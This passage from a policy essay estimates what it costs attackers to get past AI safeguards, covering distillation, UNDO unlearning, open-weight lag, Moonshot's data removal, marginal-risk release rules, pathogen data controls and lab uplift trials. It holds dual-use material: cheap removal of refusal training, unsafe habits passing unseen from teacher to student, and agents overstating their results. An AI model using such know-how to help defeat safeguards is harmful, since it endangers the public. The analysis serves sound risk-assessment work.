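Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and the accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released those models. The agencies may mean later versions, although Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, when they say this distillation ended. Still, several developers independently reported large-scale extraction,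 and the Chinese ministry defended distillation in general. The practice is hardly in doubt, but its scale and its contribution to particular models are uncertain.

### What a guarded teacher passes on

In February Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original's protections, and by September it said the protections don't transfer. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, a 2026 theory paper, makes the same argument in general terms. It describes capability as "more portable than control" but doesn't measure either.

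Results from independent tests are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20% against 18%) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But they were better at protecting private information. In one test where the prompt included examples of protecting it, they leaked it 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary models. These tests didn't measure whether the models refuse to help with weapons, but they show that a distilled model can keep some of its good behaviour.

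Whether a distilled student inherits its teacher's refusals makes little difference to safety, because an attacker can undo refusal training on a model with 6.9 billion parameters for about a dollar. It matters much more whether the student inherits the dangerous knowledge.

If the teacher refuses to write about a subject, or never learned it, the attacker gets no examples of it. Zhipu ran into this problem when it tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic, the safeguards spoiled Zhipu's results, and it eventually switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but the attacker could still use the least guarded teacher that had the skill.

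Students can also pick up behaviours that their training examples don't show. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe habits passed from teacher to student in ways that inspecting the training data wouldn't reveal. The students otherwise stayed about as capable as before, scoring 73% on school mathematics against 70% for the baseline. A teacher trained to misbehave only in response to a trigger did not pass on that behaviour, though the teacher's training had been weak. The transfer of unsafe habits is a reason to test students for hidden behaviour. However, a habit is much simpler than a body of technical knowledge, so the result doesn't show that students can learn a subject such as virology from unrelated examples.

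Distillation also transfers general ability, which is a more serious problem. Anthropic found in its own research that a student distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the training examples contain little about either. It published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is plausible, though, because a model that reasons better can make better use of the facts it has.

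Training on a teacher model's answers about harmless subjects probably wouldn't restore the biology missing from the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, since harmless fine-tuning didn't. But those models could already use documents placed in the prompt, and distillation could make them better at this. Data filtering would then still keep the facts out of the model, but it would prevent less of the overall task.

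How much distillation lowers the attacker's cost therefore depends on the least guarded teacher model. If that model will explain the dangerous subject well, the attacker can buy both the reasoning and the knowledge for about the $12,500 in the example above, regardless of the cost of training the capability from scratch. If every capable teacher refuses or lacks the knowledge, distillation supplies only the general ability, and the attacker must teach the rest from raw documents. This brings the cost back towards the recovery cost of a filtered model.

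### Distilling a model to protect it

The same limit on what a student learns can also help the developer. Lee and colleagues began with an experiment on why unlearning takes so little training to undo. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only one, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster because its weights still contained knowledge of the language.

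The researchers then trained a third model from random weights to give the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on any. A student model learns to copy its teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that those outputs don't reveal.

In practice a developer has no teacher model that completely lacks the unwanted capability, so the team repeated the test with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They tried three unlearning methods on Korean in a model with 100 million parameters and on multiplication and division in one with 300 million. For each attack they tried ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and kept the most damaging result. The distilled students resisted the attacks much better than models with unlearning alone, and some were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data.

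Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce that, the team developed a method called UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights before distilling:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × β × N

θ_old is the set of weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0 the weights stay as they were, and as α rises less of the old model survives. More erasure gives more resistance but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining would take.

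That saving applies only to a developer who has already trained the model. O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost $47,000 to retrain, and applying UNDO to it would cost roughly $28,000 to $38,000 on top of the original training. Filtering the data before training would have added only about $390. UNDO does need far less labelling, since the developer has to mark only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted. It makes most sense when a developer discovers a dangerous ability after training, or already plans to distil a large model into a small one and can do the unlearning first.

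The resistance is also less certain at realistic scale. The attacks on the Korean models ran for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. That is 0.4% of the original model's training text, a larger share than in the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. But training their 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would cost under $3.

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, their largest model, using questions about weapons-related biology and hacking. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about five percentage points and gave no clearly better trade-off than other resistant methods. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of distillation they could afford, which used only 0.015% as many tokens as Gemma's pretraining. Their explanation is plausible, since the smaller models needed 20% to 35%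 of their pretraining data at a higher level of erasure, but confirming it would require a larger run.

### What providers' countermeasures add to the cost

Providers try to make distillation harder by blocking customers who seem to be collecting training data and by making answers less useful for training a student model. Anthropic bans accounts, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning so that a student learns less from copied transcripts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about distillation campaigns and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

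There is little evidence that countermeasures have made distillation expensive. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February and about 190 million in September, after it introduced its first countermeasures. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but the campaigns continued. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

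Prices also suggest that blocking is cheap to overcome. Uren reports that Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for unauthorised access, whereas they would pay more than that price if blocking were costly to overcome. The discount overstates how cheap genuine answers are, because some sellers secretly substitute weaker models and others earn extra by selling their customers' conversations. Even so, it gives no reason to add a premium to the attacker's bill. At a discount of 70% to 90%, the $12,500 worth of answers would cost between $1,250 and $3,750, which the attacker with $10,000 could afford.

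Zhipu's retreat from Fable, which involved safeguards on a dangerous subject, is the best evidence of a countermeasure that worked. Such safeguards matter more for misuse than detecting bulk copying does, because they can block a single request. Anthropic's two reports don't show how well detection works against smaller efforts, since the smallest total in them is about 150,000 exchanges. By comparison, s1 needed only 1,000 examples.

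A cautious estimate should therefore add nothing for bulk detection and count subject safeguards only if every teacher model with the dangerous skill has them. Neither countermeasure applies to a downloadable teacher, because the attacker can collect its answers without going through a provider.

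## Checking when an unguarded model will be available

Training and distillation get cheaper gradually, but a single release can end a safeguard's protection in a day. Suppose undoing the safeguard on one model costs $5 million, and another developer then publishes an equally capable model without it. An attacker with $10,000 can download the second model, even though undoing the safeguard on the first still costs $5 million.

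The attacker still has to run the new model, which can be expensive if it is large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights need about 24 H100 chips, which cost $72 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. The attacker with $10,000 could run it for almost 140 hours. Smaller models catch up fairly soon. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year.

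How long an attacker must wait depends on which models already have the capability. If only closed models have it, the wait is the open-model lag. If the safeguarded model is open, the attacker must wait for a second open developer to catch up, which may already have happened.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on its Capabilities Index for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores. They counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis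 covering January 2023 to October 2025.

The 5% rule is generous to open models. When the researchers required the open model's own estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. They also say the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

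*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure using a simpler method. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

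The lag for K3.1 Pro grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The release-day figure is therefore the shortest wait, and it applies only to abilities at the top of the new model's range. Closed models had reached the lower scores earlier, so attackers who wanted abilities at those levels had already waited longer.

A safeguard on an open model may protect little if a better model is already available. In Raschka's data, Ergo, the best American open model, has a score of 323, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 337. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, when K3.1 Pro had already been available for almost four weeks. A safeguard on Ergo could therefore matter only for abilities in which Ergo is better than K3.1 Pro, or that Moonshot had also safeguarded.

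Other estimates are longer. Casper and colleagues cite research that put the lag at 6 to 12 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to misuse, since developers are unlikely to have trained their models for an attacker's particular task.

Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the time training takes to become affordable. At the estimated 13-fold annual decline for strong capabilities, training costs fall only about 8-fold in ten months. An attacker with $1 million would need a 150-fold drop to train a capability from scratch that now costs $150 million, so they will almost certainly get it from an open release first.

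### Why a general lag may not fit a dangerous capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem easier. An open model can therefore match a closed one on average but still be far behind or ahead in one subject.

The lag between open and closed models is best measured for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most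 of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

The lag between open-weight and closed models may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

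Judging by Epoch AI's figures, open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite for the open model GLM-5.2. CAISI matched its overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and its hacking ability to one from February 2026, a lag of about four. A reader therefore can't estimate the hacking lag by adding a fixed number of months to the general lag.

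The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI and AISI tested K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It did better than GLM-5.2, as The Decoder reported, but far worse than the leading American models, and it couldn't manage the hardest levels of exploitation. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cautions that its estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from this one benchmark.

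The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much better at general tasks than at hacking. That would make sense if the closed models K3 learned from refused to help with attacks. In that case, safeguards on closed models would lengthen the lag for the subjects they cover.

| Source | What it measured | Open-model lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
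| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

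For a capability that only closed models have, a reasonable central estimate is four to seven months, with a range of two to ten months. The range for biological weapons should be wider, because none of the specialised tests in the table covers biology and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

An unguarded model capable of some kinds of hacking is already available. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, the attacker with $10,000 could pay for about ten.

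### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can lengthen the wait for a particular capability by keeping it out of their open models. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a rare comparison of the model with and without the safeguard.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this training and traced the rise to two sources. One was security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The other was a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

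It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving it three attempts at each task. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The share of the improvement that the removal gave back is

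(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.17

or about a sixth. The released model kept the other five sixths of one generation's gain.

Percentage scores understate differences near the top of a scale, where few tasks are left to solve. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the version without the removal. On an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues (2025) used to combine benchmarks, the removal undid about 27% of the gain, compared with 17% on percentage scores.

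Moonshot had said it would release K3's weights at the end of July, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out about 96 days later. If hacking ability rose steadily over that period, these shares mean the removal set it back by roughly 16 to 26 days.

The comparison is good evidence that removing obvious security material late in training leaves most of a model's hacking ability intact. General coding practice seems to teach much of the same skill, which fits the doubt Casper and colleagues raised about filtering training data when attack and defence overlap.

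The K3 case is much weaker evidence about data filtering in general. Moonshot started from a model that had finished pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their biology data from the start, and filtering works much less well when it begins partway through training. Biology may also be easier to separate from harmless subjects than hacking is from programming.

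The comparison also doesn't show what it would cost to restore the missing 9.5 points, because both scores describe models before any attacker has fine-tuned them. It could take very little training, since the model already has most of the skill. The test is also Moonshot's own, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the version Moonshot withheld.

Attackers could already download a better model than the safeguarded K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the best open alternative, solved 85.7% of the same tasks by Moonshot's count. An attacker who used it instead regained almost half of the 9.5 percentage points that Moonshot had removed, so the safeguard lowered the best score available to attackers by only 4.8 points.

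### Judging a release by what it adds

The comparison with DeepSeek's model assesses marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, is the main example of a developer using this idea to decide whether to release a model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before anyone else could, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

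They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with closed and open models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework for both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially so. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The design suits open weights because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into, whereas a test of the model as released would mostly have measured its refusals. It also assumes an attacker with staff and equipment as good as OpenAI's. But it could test only methods that existed at the time, and the weights will still be available when better methods arrive. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model.

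Critics of marginal risk object that each release justifies the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores at most five points above the best open model on a hacking test. With DeepSeek's model at 85.7%, Moonshot could have released K3.1 Pro without removing anything, because its score of 90.5% is only 4.8 points higher. The next model would then be compared with 90.5%. Each release follows the rule, but after several, attackers have a capability that nobody would have approved in one step.

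Moonshot's own rule has a similar weakness. The company argues that K3.1 Pro doesn't extend the limits of hacking ability because it lags closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule sets a minimum delay but no limit on ability, so open models may become as dangerous as closed ones three months later. It also treats an ability in a closed model as if it were freely available, even though the provider can still block attackers.

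Supporters of the marginal test can reply that it correctly describes what one developer's decision changes. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, holding back a second one protects nobody from that attacker. Lawfare similarly argues that freely available models are already so useful for hacking that attackers can no longer be kept from AI's offensive abilities. Open models can also help defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals.

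The stronger reply is to add a fixed limit. OpenAI did this in effect when it tested whether gpt-oss reached the "High" level as well as whether it added much to existing open models. A developer that won't release anything above a set level of danger, whatever others have published, can't justify crossing it by pointing to a series of small steps. But once someone else has crossed the limit, a developer that still holds back gives up the benefits of release and prevents little misuse.

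The marginal test therefore helps estimate whether a safeguard deters anyone today, but it is a poor rule for a whole industry because each developer treats the others' releases as fixed, even though their releases together determine what attackers can download.

### How many developers take part

If every open developer adopted a safeguard, an unguarded model would take longer to appear. Published reports aren't enough to reliably estimate what share of leading developers filter their data or test their models after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that developers often leave out how much data they filtered and how much compute they used to do it, so a count based on these reports could miss some developers who filter.

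The public evidence is mostly individual cases. OpenAI filtered data for gpt-oss, with little effect, and tested the model after hostile fine-tuning. Moonshot removed data and measured the effect, but its published comparison doesn't include an attack on the weights.

Other leading open models showed little resistance to hacking requests in outside tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers. These results are about refusals, which are cheap to undo, and don't show what the developers had filtered.

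Partial adoption of safeguards helps less than it might seem, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If five developers can each build a model with the dangerous capability, and each has a 90% chance of protecting it well, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%. With ten developers it is 35%. This assumes they decide independently. A shared standard or a law could improve the odds, while competition could make them worse. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk didn't cover open models at the time.

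A careful developer still gains the time before another developer releases a comparable unguarded model. Raschka found that the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the leading open developer protected its model perfectly and the next one, three months behind, added no safeguards, the protection would last about three months, even if it cost $100 million to undo.

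## Adding the costs of data, skill and physical work

An attacker who can afford the compute, or who has downloaded an unguarded model, may still lack training data, engineering skill or a laboratory. These costs don't fall at the annual rate *r* that applies to training. As a first approximation, they stay constant:

total cost after t years = K ÷ r^t + F

*K* is the cost of compute today and *F* is the cost of everything else. Suppose both are $50,000 and *r* is 4, the estimate for capabilities in that price range. After two years the compute costs about $3,100, but the total has fallen only from $100,000 to about $53,100.

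In practice *F* changes too, for reasons that differ from one cost to the next.

| Cost | What changes it | How to project it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Better algorithms, cheaper chips | Divide by *r* each year |
| Public data | Already cheap | Close to zero |
| Restricted or unpublished data | Leaks, theft, new experiments | Constant until a leak, then close to zero |
| Engineering with known methods | More capable AI agents | Falls fast |
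| Inventing new methods | Expert researchers, some help from AI | Falls more slowly |
| Laboratory work | Equipment, materials, practice, better advice | Roughly constant, but needs new tests as models improve |

### Why filtering depends on scarce data

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data doesn't stop an attacker from finding that material elsewhere and giving it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could still use documents placed in the prompt.

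If the material removed from the training data is in the public literature, the attacker only has to find, select and clean it. Language models can do much of that work, so filtering adds little to the attacker's costs beyond the compute needed to train the model on that material.

Some datasets are available only on application, so an attacker must get past the reviewers or obtain a copy from someone who has one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request. Applying may be free, but it takes time and creates a record that could expose the attacker. If one copy leaked, anyone could get the data without that delay or record.

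Unpublished data gives the strongest protection. The attacker must steal it or repeat the experiments that produced it, and repeating them takes the laboratory and expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

Evo 2, an open-weight model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, is a case where the missing data is public. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with the chip company Nvidia and others. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, to predict which one comes next.

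Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says that Evo 2's developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms because of ethical and safety risks. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the technical paper by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a narrower exclusion, in which the team removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

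The exclusion weakened the model as intended. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and that its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in experiments.

But the developers released the weights and the training code, and the genomes they left out are in public databases. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering training data this way may not be very effective, because fine-tuning can quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases.

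### Proposals to control hazardous data

If filtering fails because the removed data is easy to get, governments could make the most dangerous data harder to get. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Some of them co-wrote *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science* that proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassessing the restrictions.

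Bloomfield and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. They sort data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
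| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results would leave it. The operator could also forbid them from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a major outbreak.

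The plan would cover only newly created data. The viral genomes left out of Evo 2's training data fit level 1, but copies that are already public would stay public. The plan would therefore mainly help by restricting data from future experiments, especially those that measure what a virus does as well as recording its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling such measurements would also make open models safer to release, because attackers would have less data to fine-tune them on.

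The research organisation RAND published a report in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) says the report sets out nine strategies, including protecting biological datasets and tools.

It is difficult to decide which data to restrict. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would block risky predictions but leave the related beneficial ones intact. The main option is to exclude "large swaths of data". This is a stronger objection to filtering than to access control, because under access control approved scientists could still train on the restricted data. But it suggests that a narrow list of restricted data would miss some of the data that matters.

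*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) suggests that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. They write that the levels will need revision if models can infer the most hazardous traits from ordinary sequences.

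Synthetic data could weaken the controls further, because a restricted dataset is no longer scarce if a model can generate a usable substitute. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) argues in general terms that synthetic data "potentially debases" attempts to govern AI through data or compute.

Synthetic data is probably a better substitute for some kinds of data than for others. A capable teacher model can write explanations of published science for a few cents each, so restricting textbooks would achieve little. But a model can only predict the results of unpublished experiments, and someone without a laboratory can't tell which predictions are wrong. Synthetic data is therefore a smaller threat to controls on new measurements, though the threat will grow as predictions improve. The five-level plan already allows for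 this in one case by restricting some protein structures that a model has predicted from viral sequences.

### Which engineering skills AI can replace

An attacker with a model and data still has to prepare the data, run the training, fix what breaks and test the result. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can do more and more of this work.

METR tracks AI models' progress by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 10-fold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable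 answers.

METR valued the human work behind the NanoGPT speedrun at about $150 an hour. At that rate, 27 hours of skilled work would cost about $4,000, a large part of a $10,000 budget. With an AI agent, the attacker no longer has to hire an engineer, though the agent may need several attempts. Fine-tuning also suits agents because the training error quickly shows whether the model is learning. A provider can stop its agents from doing this work for a suspicious customer, but downloadable models gain similar skills within months.

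Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a similar failure. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

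The cost of applying a known method is therefore falling fast, while the cost of inventing one is falling more slowly. If ordinary fine-tuning can remove a safeguard, an attacker's lack of engineering skill adds almost no protection. It would add more if removing the safeguard required a new kind of attack, but only until somebody published that attack.

Judging the result also remains hard. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their success. An attacker without expertise might believe such claims and spend the whole budget on a model that sounds knowledgeable but gives bad advice.

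### How much AI helps in the laboratory

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology problems, it raised accuracy from 5% to 28%.

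The models themselves did better still. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial the previous summer notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial was meant to test whether that knowledge would help a beginner in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial comes close to measuring what an unguarded model adds to internet access.

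Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

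Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier.

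The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Even at that limit, the internet group's 6.6% success rate would rise only to about 15%, and the participants didn't have to pay for or stock the laboratory.

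The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing experiments rather than reading about them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) identified another cause from the participants' conversations with the models, which often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help. But Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test whether more beginners would succeed with the better advice.

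Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and call inexperience a weak security strategy in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills. Their argument is a good reason not to assume the trial's low success rates will last. Still, more than nine in ten participants failed to finish in eight weeks, with or without AI, so even skills that look basic to experts take beginners a long time to learn.

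Current agents also have trouble planning experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were drawn from the laboratory's actual decisions. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests they could improve quickly.

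### Why cyberattack is different

A cyberattack has almost no physical steps. The attacker needs a computer and a network connection, and can often test the attack on a copy of the target software within seconds. In biology, by contrast, a failed experiment can take days and use up materials.

Some attacks remain expensive. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, distinguish a suspected flaw in a program from a finished exploit chain, which combines flaws and techniques to reliably give an attacker control. AI has made suspected flaws cheap to find. Finished chains were still expensive in 2024, when the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for secret ways into an iPhone and up to $3 million for Chrome.

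Those prices pay for secrecy, reliability and exclusive use, which many attackers don't need. GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox, for example, work only on computers without the latest security fixes. Many attackers don't need a software flaw either. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 22% of break-ins began with stolen or misused passwords and 20% with software flaws.

The remaining costs of a cyberattack are mostly for skilled work on a computer, and much of that work has a checkable result. Agents are improving fastest on tasks with checkable results, so *F* in the formula above can be small for hacking and keep shrinking. For biology, *F* includes materials, equipment and practice that cheaper compute doesn't replace.

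### Does a $10,000 safeguard matter?

This difference affects a common argument against cost-raising safeguards. Suppose undoing the safeguard on a biological model costs $10,000 and the rest of the weapons effort costs $200,000. Anyone who can pay $200,000 can probably find another $10,000, which is only 5% more, so the safeguard deters almost nobody.

The argument is easy to state exactly. If an attacker has a total budget *B* and needs the model, the safeguard changes the outcome only when

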